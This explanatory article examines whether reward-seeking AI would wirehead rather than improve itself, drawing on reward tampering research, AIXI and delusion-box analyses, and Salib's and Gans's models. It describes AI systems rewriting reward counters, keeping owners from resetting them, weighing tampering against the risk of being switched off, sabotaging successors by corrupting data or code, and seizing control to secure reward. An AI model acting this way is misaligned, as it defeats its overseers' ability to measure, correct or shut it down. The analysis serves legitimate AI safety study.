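# Would a Reward-Seeking AI Wirehead Rather Than Improve Itself?

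## Reward, wireheading and self-improvement: the ideas the claim uses

In AI, wireheading is when a system that seeks a reward takes control of that reward and sets it to its maximum, without doing the work its designers meant to reward. Some sceptics use the idea to dispute the forecast that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They argue that a reward-seeking AI clever enough to rewrite itself will find it far easier to tamper with its reward than to become more capable, so it will tamper, and its self-improvement will stall. The AI researcher Joscha Bach summarised this argument in his half-joking "Lebowski theorem". The argument depends on the AI seeking reward, which not every AI need do.

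### Reward, on the example of a cleaning robot

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its hazards with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot is the agent. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image of the floor, and picks an action, such as rolling forward, mopping or returning to the charger. The action changes the office, and the robot receives a number called the reward signal. The program that computes this number is the reward function. It might, for example, subtract a point for every mess in the camera's view.

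Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formal version. At step t the world is in state S(t). This state and the agent's action A(t) determine the probabilities of the next state S(t+1), and the reward R(t) depends on the current state. The agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of the sum R(1) + R(2) + … + R(m), where m is the number of steps.

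Textbook treatments assume that the designer has picked the rewards well, so that finishing the task gives the largest total reward. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Physical machinery turns the state of the office into the observed reward: a camera, a computer running the reward function and perhaps a channel through which the owner sends corrections. Amodei and colleagues point out that even the score in a board game needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it.

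A reward-seeking agent chooses actions for the observed reward they will bring, whatever produces it. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as anything that optimizes a reward signal, and they leave aside whether training with rewards produces such an agent. Months of reward for clean floors might instead give the robot only a habit of mopping, or the goal of keeping the floor clean rather than getting reward.

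### Exploiting the measure, or changing the meter

Reward hacking means getting high reward in ways the designer did not intend. It often happens because the designer chose a poor measure. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans well, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then get reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Similarly, a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can get more reward by making messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues connect the bleach case with what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In both cases the robot leaves the reward function alone and the function runs exactly as written, but it measures the wrong thing.

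Even a sensible measure can cause this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the owner simplifies the reward to one point per room. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), although the owner would prefer the clean kitchen (3, against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2, the simplification would be harmless, because no smaller set of rooms would be worth more to the owner than a larger one.

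In reward tampering, by contrast, the agent interferes with the reward signal or with whatever computes it. The robot might rewrite the mess-counting program so that it returns the highest possible score whatever the floor looks like. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that replaces its reward function with a version that is always at maximum, which is wireheading in the strict sense. They also count interference with the information that reaches the reward function as tampering, which would include a robot switching off its camera to avoid seeing messes, even though its program is still intact.

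People use "wireheading" loosely, which causes trouble when they cite evidence. An article in The Conversation on the history of the idea applies the word to a kitchen robot that pours cleaning fluid down the sink, while Amodei and colleagues reserve it for agents that replace or corrupt their reward mechanism. The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward model can in principle stop an agent from exploiting a flawed measure, but tampering bypasses or changes the model itself.

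The difference between a bad measure and tampering matters even more for self-improvement. A robot rewarded for bleach still has to get bleach, and a more capable robot could get more of it, so a bad measure gives it no reason to stop improving. But once a robot's reward counter reads the maximum, it has no higher reading to work for as long as the setting lasts. The sceptics' argument that a reward-seeking AI would stop improving itself therefore depends on tampering, and really only on wireheading.

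### The rats behind the word

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was giving brief electric shocks to the brain of a rat as it wandered about an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). In later tests, rats could use a lever to deliver the current to themselves. Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to The Conversation, they reported a rate of 1,920 responses an hour, or about one every two seconds.

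Four years later, Olds (1958) described much more extreme behaviour in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the best position, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next stimulation, and tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal. But Olds also reported that some animals became satiated. A rat with its electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day.

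No rats died in the original experiments, The Conversation notes, despite the popular story that they pressed the lever until they starved. Studies from 1965 onwards did find that some hungry rats neglected food for the current. In one of the more careful tests, *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978), sixteen rats could choose between two levers for half an hour a day over four days. One lever stimulated the brain, and the other gave water to thirsty rats and, in a later round, food to hungry ones. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water and later neglected the food, while the other eight kept drinking and eating. Seven of the eight neglectful rats had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres central to the brain's reward system, and the eighth had its electrode in a region where that tract converges. None of the rats that kept eating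 had an electrode in the bundle.

Rossi and Stutz also recorded each rat's pattern of self-stimulation and later replayed it into the rat's brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water no less than before. The stimulation had evidently not suppressed their hunger or thirst, and the more likely explanation is that they wanted the stimulation more than food or water.

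Later results make the effect look narrower still. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats that received stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle for up to six weeks lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The paper presents this as refuting the starvation story, which seems too strong because the rats did not control the current and so never had to choose between it and food. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let rats choose between stimulation and sugar pellets. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference.

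It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Olds soon announced that he had found the brain's "pleasure centers", but neuroscientists have since suggested that the current may produce craving ("wanting") without enjoyment ("liking"). Stimulation through some electrodes made rats eat several times their normal amount, but their facial reactions to sweetness showed no added pleasure. By then, the pleasure interpretation had already entered fiction. Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 story, "Death by Ecstasy", and other writers extended the idea to whole civilizations lost in artificial pleasure, which they offered as a reason why astronomers find no aliens.

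The rat experiments are suggestive for AI because they show that a reward signal can be separated from the things it normally tracks. A wire can supply the signal without food or water, and some rats then go without both. The analogy needs only a signal that steers behaviour, whether or not the rats enjoy it. Everitt and colleagues list the experiments among their examples of tampering with a reward function. They add that people can easily see how such exploits bring more reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced system designed to maximize reward could not find them too.

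That reasoning would stand without the rat experiments, which do little to strengthen it. An experimenter did the surgery, and the rat learned to press a lever. No rat located its own reward circuits or compared a future with the wire to a future without one. The wireheading argument concerns an agent that works out beforehand that it can tamper with its reward and then tries to do it. The experiments also don't show whether a program would be more or less prone to wireheading than a rat. Hunger and fatigue can pull a rat off the lever, whereas a program that maximizes a single number has no rival drives and might be more single-minded than any animal. But a trained program may not be pursuing the number at all.

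### Good's explosion, and why a machine would want one

The forecast that the claim disputes goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines". Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI makes itself or its successor more capable, and the added capability makes the next improvement easier. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this as reinvesting cognition, by analogy with reinvesting capital.

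How fast the loop would run is a separate dispute. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that ordinary exponential growth is slower than most advocates have in mind, since an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad doubts that such growth could last, because good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

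Thorstad questions whether machines could keep improving at such a pace. Someone can accept that they could and still make the wireheading argument. Good moved from what the machine *could* design to what *would* then happen, and that step requires the machine to be motivated to use its talents to build better machines rather than do something else.

On the standard account, an agent has that motive even if nobody gave it one, because more capability helps with almost any goal. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's early warnings, of a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It might dismantle roads, buildings and human bodies to get matter for more circuits, because more circuits mean better chess. Other writers call these "basic AI drives" or "instrumental goals", but Hibbard prefers to call them actions,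 which is sensible because the machine only has to calculate that larger circuits win more games and doesn't need to desire power.

The word "almost" is needed because an agent that can fully achieve its goal through some small act already within its power has little to gain from more capability. Hibbard's chess machine shows how a shortcut can displace improvement even when the goal is demanding. Faced with a rival machine that might beat it, the chess machine may calculate that the solution is to smash the rival.

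A reward-seeking agent can take a shortcut by tampering with how its reward is measured. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. If the cleaning robot can redesign itself, then giving itself a better planner and faster arms meets this definition, because it could clear more messes. Rewriting the mess counter also meets it, if the robot can reach the code. The definition does not rank the two goals, and a robot might even want the upgrade in order to get at the counter. If the robot instead had a utility function that scored the real state of the floor, it would still have reason to upgrade itself but would gain nothing from a false reading on the counter.

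## The argument, premise by premise

Joscha Bach tweeted in 2018 that no superintelligent AI will bother to do anything "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, describes the tweet as a tongue-in-cheek answer to people who worry about Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer". Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and which keeps improving itself until it has turned the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's reply was that such a machine would notice that hacking its reward function is easier.

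*Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018), a survey of the whole subject, credits Bach in its entry on AI but words the theorem differently: "No AI will bother after hacking its own reward function." Bach compared the difficulty of two things an AI might do, while in the survey's version the AI does nothing more once it has tampered with its reward function. The wireheading argument needs both claims, because an AI could find tampering easy and still have more to do afterwards.

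An earlier version of the idea appears in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, which the blog post quotes. Lem's machines become clever enough to ask whether it is easier to do a job or to get out of it, and one kind pretends to be stupid so that people will leave it alone. But a reward-seeking agent need not be lazy like Lem's machines, because effort counts against a plan only if it reduces the agent's reward. "Harder", in Bach's sentence, therefore has to mean slower, riskier or involving a greater loss of reward.

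In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) had already argued in earnest that any superintelligence people design will end up inert. He illustrates this with a sliding-block puzzle of eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. A program loses one point per move and gains 100 if it puts the tiles in order. The shortest solution takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. Menezes then lets the program replace the scoring rule with one that returns infinity for any arrangement. No score can be higher, so the program changes the rule and never orders the tiles.

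Switching to the new rule gets the higher score here only because Menezes scores the switch by the new rule. If the program used its existing rule, it would predict a negative score for leaving the tiles in disorder, and it would solve the puzzle instead.

In the forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a self-described "uninformed, occasional lurker" raises the same idea, asking why an AI that can rewrite itself would not just add to its reward number in a loop. On this view, the most common failure in building advanced AI would be a machine that "bricks" itself, meaning that it stops responding to commands and loses interest in everything else. Developers could make the number harder to reach, but their safeguards would become less effective as the machine got smarter.

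The lurker then found that others had already described hackable rewards as a "safety valve". On that view, an AI smart enough to hack its reward has no need to spend time becoming smarter, so hackable rewards at least mildly limit how capable an AI can become. If safety researchers make AIs unable or unwilling to tamper with their rewards, they remove this limit, and the AIs may then grow past the human level and find other ways around their instructions. Moderate progress in safety could then be more dangerous than very little progress, although even the idea's defenders treat this last step as speculative.

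### Five premises

Taken together, these versions give an argument with five premises:

1. The system chooses its actions to maximize its reward signal.
2. It can alter that signal, and it judges the alteration by the reward it would then receive.
3. Tampering is cheaper than becoming more capable, and the system is able to do it first.
4. Once the signal is at its maximum, more capability adds nothing.
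5. All this holds for every system that could drive an intelligence explosion.

A made-up case with the cleaning robot shows how the premises work together. Suppose the robot will run for 10,000 time steps, its counter can show at most 100 points per step, and its cleaning now earns 40. If it just keeps cleaning, it collects 400,000 points. If it first spends 1,000 steps building itself a better planner, earning nothing during that time, and then earns 60 points a step, it collects 540,000. If it instead spends ten steps rewriting the counter, again earning nothing, and then gets 100 points a step, it collects 999,000. A robot that maximizes its reward signal would therefore rewrite the counter. After that, a better planner would add no points, so the robot would have no reason to build one.

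**Seeking reward.** A robot that wanted a clean floor rather than a high count would not value the 999,000 points and would build the planner. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is similar, because its goal is paperclips rather than a signal that reports them. Bach's theorem applies to it only if its goal is really the signal. An AI that still cares about paperclips would have reason not to drug itself into no longer caring about them, as the AI in the blog post does, because it would foresee that this leads to fewer paperclips.

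Critics often say that a chess machine would know that editing its tally of wins doesn't win any games. Defenders of the argument reply that the machine may well know this but would have no reason to care if its developers rewarded it for the tally. They also accuse the critics of inconsistency. If it is so hard to give an AI a safe goal, they say, it should be just as hard to give it a goal of winning at chess that is firm enough to keep it from taking shortcuts. The critics respond that a catastrophe takes only one failure among many attempts, so they need not think that good goals are impossible to instil. The defenders are right that an AI might not adopt the goal its developers intended, but it might not adopt reward as its goal either. It might instead adopt some third goal that happened to go along with reward during training.

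**Judging the change by its result.** A robot that cannot reach its counter has to go on cleaning, and even one that can might judge the change with its present mess-counting program, as Menezes's puzzle-solver could have done, and see no benefit. Theorists can set aside the question of access by imagining that an agent has a device such as Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own inputs. They can then ask only whether the agent would use it. If the agent maximizes the reward it receives, tampering is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave", according to *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

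If a lock on the counter took 9,000 steps to break, tampering would earn the robot only 100,000 points, and it would do better to build the planner. If the robot needed the planner to break the lock, it would have to improve itself before it could tamper. An AI that learns to tamper only after many rounds of self-improvement has already been through much of the intelligence explosion that the argument is supposed to rule out.

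**Nothing left to gain.** Once the counter reads 100 at every step, the robot is indifferent to improvement, not opposed to it. Even this indifference depends on the counter staying at 100. If the owner will reset the counter at step 5,000 and put the robot back to cleaning, its total falls from 999,000 points to 699,000. An upgrade that let it keep the owner away could then recover up to 300,000 points. So the premise holds only if the reward is at its maximum and is secure, or at least secure enough that more capability would not help.

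**No exceptions.** The wireheading argument requires that nobody ever solve the wireheading problem for any AI able to start an intelligence explosion. The first four premises are about a single system, so other systems could still improve themselves, and an AI that wireheads stops competing with them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier conclusion that nobody has solved the problem for rational, self-improving optimizers above a certain level of ability. A defender might cite this conclusion, but it covers only rational optimizers, and researchers may yet solve the problem.

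### Harmless, stalled or never built

Some people conclude from these premises that a wireheaded AI is harmless, others that it stops improving, and others that training will never produce a superintelligence because every candidate will wirehead first. The premises are most directly relevant to whether the AI stops improving.

An AI can stop improving and still be dangerous at the level it has reached. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a reward maximizer that takes over the world and neutralizes anyone who might threaten its dominance, so that it can give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. This agent is a wirehead, and it is dangerous. The same paper proposes a safer agent, BoMAI, that chooses its actions only for the reward in its current episode, a limited stretch of interaction, so it has nothing to gain from changing the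 outside world in any particular way. BoMAI is safer because its designers limited what it counts as reward and for how long, a protection that wireheading doesn't provide.

A recent proposal would also deliberately build an AI that is easy to satisfy. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Anders and Alex worry that flawed rewards will teach models to cheat, and that worse motives may come with the cheating. They suggest giving the model a simple drive to score well on its current task. This drive would channel the effects of bad rewards into something manageable, as a dam's spillway carries off flood water. When people later use the model, the developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it does nothing dangerous. The drive would then stop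 affecting its behaviour, and because the model is so easily satisfied, it would have less to gain from seizing power.

This would give some support to the hope that a satisfied reward-seeker is safe, but only after much design work. The model has to believe its developers' promises, care only about the current task, and keep these traits throughout its use. When it is satisfied, its other motives take over rather than leaving it idle, and Anders and Alex are unsure whether good motives would survive the training. They also see a risk that the model would lose its drive to think hard or retry a problem, which would be a mild version of the stall that the wireheading argument predicts. They were still running their first experiments when they published the idea.

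The safety valve depends on the claim that training never gets as far as superintelligence. Its defenders point out that training has to produce a superintelligence, and an AI that learns to hack its reward at a middling level will never get further. But developers are watching, and an AI that only tends its own reward counter is useless to them, so they will secure the counter or try another design, whether or not safety researchers help. Salib (2024) argues similarly in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that developers will discard AIs that visibly wirehead early in training. Training would then favour AIs that don't wirehead, or that hide it, though he thinks the hidden kind less likely.

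Defending the claim would require showing that every repair fails before the AI becomes superintelligent. Menezes comes closest, since he thinks protection is ultimately futile. He argues that a superintelligence can, by definition, get past a safeguard in ways its human designers cannot think of, including by manipulating people. But he takes the term from Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and such an intellect might still be unable to get past some safeguards.

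Even on Menezes's account, the protection holds for a while. He draws a scale of intelligence that marks human level and, above it, a "protection limit" at which an AI can defeat the best safeguards humans can build. Between the two, he says, the usual dangers of AI apply. Better safeguards raise the limit and so widen this dangerous range. They also give the AI more time to set off an evolutionary process. The AIs that survived it would be those that strive to persist, and he expects such AIs to threaten humanity. He thus reaches the safety valve's paradox, that better protection can mean more danger. He also allows for AIs well above human level that have not yet wireheaded, and nothing in his account stops them from improving themselves in the meantime.

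### Wireheading among the obstacles to an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers helps place the argument in *The Singularity*, where he divides the forecast into three steps. Human-level AI arrives within centuries, AI that exceeds the human level follows within decades, and AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse arrives within decades after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include catastrophes and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters are a lack of interest in creating successors or a decision not to create them.

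Chalmers treats diminishing returns separately, as a "structural obstacle", because in that case the capacity to design better systems fails. Thorstad's complaint that good ideas become harder to find belongs in that category. Wireheading is a motivational defeater, since a wireheaded AI may still be able to build a better one but have no reason to. It could interrupt the forecast at any step. The safety-valve idea places wireheading before AIs get much beyond the human level, while Menezes places it some way above that level.

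Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind to prevent an intelligence explosion, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. The sceptics are therefore attacking what a careful defender of the forecast considers its weak point. But Chalmers also notes that a single AI beyond the human level could overcome such a defeater if it came first and greatly valued building better AIs. If it came later, other AIs might hold it back. A wireheaded AI might do this to protect its reward, but then it could hardly be inert.

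### Two arguments without wireheading

An AI might also lack the motivation to improve itself for reasons unrelated to tampering. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI would fear its own improved version for the same reasons that people fear advanced AI. Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, because that used to bring the reward. It now considers building a more capable successor with the same reward function. The successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient than bending them, and come to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see this as wasting metal on the wrong activity. The successor would also be powerful enough to get its way, so the first AI does better not to build it.

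The mechanism is "goal misgeneralization", in which an AI learns to pursue something that coincided with the rewarded goal in training. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn reward. When the experimenters put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys, including those it could not use, before opening the last chest.

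Salib expects AIs to recognize this danger before they can improve themselves, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk but only a few can advance the state of the art in AI. Making a successor that shares its creator's goals is harder still, and nobody has solved that problem for AI in general. He therefore predicts that progress will stop at about the human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. People might keep building better AIs anyway, and Salib suggests that existing AIs could try to stop them by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. He accepts that some upgrades, such as faster hardware, would be less risky, though even these might change an AI's priorities.

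Salib's argument and the wireheading argument reach similar conclusions about different AIs. He considers an AI that shares the same reward function, on the same hardware, with its successor. He says this would not reassure the AI, because it may not care about the reward function at all. An AI that did care about its reward would have much less to fear, because a successor that brought in more reward through the same counter would be an improvement by its own standard. A sceptic could therefore try to combine the two arguments and say that reward-seeking AIs will wirehead while the rest will be afraid to improve. That would go some way towards covering every system that could drive an intelligence explosion, but it would still leave out any AI that learned to pass its goals on to its successors reliably.

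Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a narrower result with an economic model. In his "jungle" economy, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. A paperclip-making AI begins with no strength but can use resources to gain it. If each unit of strength brings in more resources than it takes to gain, the AI keeps adding strength until it is the strongest agent and takes everything. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specializes in power. The paperclip AI now faces the same problem that people face with AI. A power-seeking AI would use all the resources it could get to gain more power, including the paperclip AI's own, and leave the paperclip AI making no paperclips. So the paperclip AI never switches it on.

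Gans thinks the paperclip AI could not rely on its power-seeking creation to obey an order to hand over what it seizes and then shut down. The creation could never be certain that its job was done, and shutting down is irreversible, so it would keep running and gathering power just in case.

Self-improvement continues in Gans's model. His paperclip AI switches on research AIs because they gain no power over it and it can withhold resources from them. It keeps getting better at making paperclips, but has to obtain its materials by trade. Salib considers the model's assumptions highly debatable, and Gans himself notes that his result would fail if one AI could rewrite itself and commit the new version to its old goals. That AI would need no separate AI to seek power on its behalf, so takeover would become possible again. The wireheading argument is usually about an AI that edits its own code,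 so Gans's result does little to support doubts that such an AI would wirehead.

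## Reward maximizers in the AIXI model

The second premise of the wireheading argument is that an AI that can change its reward signal judges the change by the reward it would then receive. This premise was an assumption in the cleaning-robot example. The formal case for it comes from work on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of perfect intelligence. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, so the only open question is what it would do with access to its own reward signal.

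### A perfect reward maximizer

In each cycle, AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. Rewards may be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about the environment, but it remembers every action, observation and reward.

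AIXI considers every way the environment could work that a computer could simulate. Each possibility is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that follow. AIXI discards any program whose output doesn't match what the agent has actually received. Many programs remain, and AIXI gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 12-bit program has a quarter of the weight of a 10-bit program. This rule favours simple explanations. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method of prediction.

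AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed last cycle m, its horizon. Suppose that only those two programs remain, so that the shorter one has four-fifths of the weight. If AIXI goes left, the shorter program predicts a total reward of 10 and the longer one predicts 0, for an average of 8. If it goes right, they predict 6 and 20, for an average of 8.8. AIXI goes right, although the likelier program favours left. The full calculation also takes into account that AIXI will learn from each new observation and choose its later actions accordingly. In symbols, its action in cycle k is

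a(k) = arg max Σ … max Σ [r(k) + … + r(m)] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The maxima are over the actions a(k) to a(m), and the sums that alternate with them are over the observations and rewards that could follow each action. The last sum is over every program q that outputs the history o(1)r(1) … o(m)r(m) when a universal computer runs it with the actions a(1) … a(m) as input. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He said its major drawback is that no computer can calculate its actions. "Most intelligent" here means that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though other agents can beat AIXI in a particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

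The formula contains the rewards r(k) to r(m) but not the program that computes them. This settles an ambiguity in the second premise. Menezes's puzzle-solver held its old scoring rule inside itself, so it could have judged a new rule by the old one. AIXI receives numbers from outside and tries to maximize their sum, so it has no earlier rule for judging a tampered number worthless. For such an agent, the second premise follows from the first, as long as the agent can alter the reward signal.

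It would also be hard to teach AIXI that the reward number stands for something else. Suppose one program rewards the cleaning robot according to how clean the floor is, and another rewards it according to what the mess counter shows. While nobody touches the counter, both programs predict the same rewards, so AIXI can't rule out either. Their predictions differ only when the counter doesn't match the floor. But the robot's reward arrives through the counter, so that test can only favour the second program. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach this conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* for an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observations. The agent may decide that its owners were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that. It then has an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward.

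### The delusion box

The best-known analysis of what AIXI-like agents would do with such an opportunity is by Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which represents the ordinary world, and a "delusion box", which represents any mechanism that lets the agent alter its own inputs, for example by reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Everything the inner environment sends to the agent first passes through the delusion box.

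Each of the agent's actions also has two parts. One acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on whatever the environment sends back. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have these two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider a box as likely as their argument requires.

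They then compare four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does. The agents differ in their utility function, which scores each history of inputs and actions, and in their horizon function, which sets how much the score at each future step counts.

The reinforcement-learning agent is essentially AIXI. Its utility at each step is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and it gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed number of steps ahead. Since the reward is part of the input, the agent can get the maximum total reward by setting the box to replace the reward with 1 at every step.

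The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Because the agent recognises the goal from its observations, faking the right observations is worth more to it than bringing them about if faking takes fewer steps. For example, suppose the goal is to see a clean floor in one camera image, and mopping the floor clean takes ten steps. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses the delusion box by the time it puts the probability that the box exists above 2^(1−10), or about 0.2%. This threshold falls as the number of steps needed to actually reach the goal increases.

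The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. In an environment of weight 2^(−n), a predictor like AIXI's makes roughly n mistakes before it has learned the environment, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose the agent's actual environment has weight 2^(−1,000), while all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−50). The agent then needs about 1,000 mistakes to learn its actual environment but only about 50 to become convinced that it has a box, and from then on it can feed itself a sequence that it always predicts correctly.

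The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future time, so it looks for observations it could not have predicted. A box cannot supply these, because every world with a box would print whatever the agent told the box to print. In the example, an agent using the box could never reduce the total weight of the environments it hasn't ruled out below 2^(−50), whereas watching the inner environment could reduce it to 2^(−1,000).

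Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use. They argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. That seems premature, since an agent interested only in surprising observations might be useless or dangerous in other ways.

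The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal but still deceives itself, because its goal depends on what it observes. This complicates the sceptics' first premise in a way that supports their case. An agent can resist the delusion box only if its utility function scores something other than its raw inputs, such as the state of the world in its own model.

Using the box would also leave the agents in very different conditions. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to replace their observations, so they blind themselves to the world. The reinforcement learner needs to overwrite only one number, so it can still see the world and reason about it. Ring and Orseau therefore think the comparison with human drug use fits it less well than it fits the other agents. In this model, wireheading does not make a reward maximizer less capable.

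### How sure the agent has to be

A reinforcement learner that is unsure whether a box exists has to weigh the chance of perfect reward against the reward it already gets. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 at each step when the box exists, and at worst 0 when it doesn't. Trying is therefore worth at least p. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists, and at best 1 when it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent is certain to prefer the box once

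p > pr + 1 − p

which rearranges to p(2 − r) > 1, or p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that receives no reward without the box will use it by the time p passes 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.67 if the agent receives 0.5 per step without the box, and to 0.91 if it receives 0.9. An agent that already does well needs to be surer because it has little to gain from tampering and a lot to lose if the attempt fails. A higher reward can delay tampering in this model, but it can't prevent it as long as r is below 1 and the agent can become sure enough.

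These figures are upper limits. Ring and Orseau say the agent uses the box "no later than" this point because they assumed the worst case for tampering, in which a world without a box would give honest work a perfect 1 and a failed attempt nothing. If honest work instead earns r whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt still earns nothing, trying to tamper is worth p and working is worth r. The agent then tampers as soon as p exceeds r.

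| Average reward without the box (r) | Ring and Orseau's limit, 1/(2 − r) | Threshold if honest work always earns r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The limit is therefore close to the mark for an agent that earns well, and much too cautious for one that earns little.

A failed attempt might also lose an agent little reward. What happens after a failure can matter far more to the agent's choice than the size of the reward. The cleaning robot could collect 400,000 points by cleaning or 999,000 by rewriting its counter. If it tries to rewrite the counter and fails, it loses only ten steps of cleaning, or 400 points, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than about 1 in 1,500. But if the owner would notice a failure and switch the robot off, the robot would lose all 400,000 points by failing, and the attempt would need about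 a 40% chance of success to be worthwhile.

The argument also assumes that the agent has learned about the box, but AIXI doesn't always explore enough to learn what it needs. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis on browser demonstrations of AIXI-like agents, Aslanides (2016) gave one agent a strong initial belief that the squares next to it were traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, and 1 point per step while waiting in its corner. It waited there for the entire run, although the grid had no traps. A reward maximizer with a similar belief about tampering might never try it.

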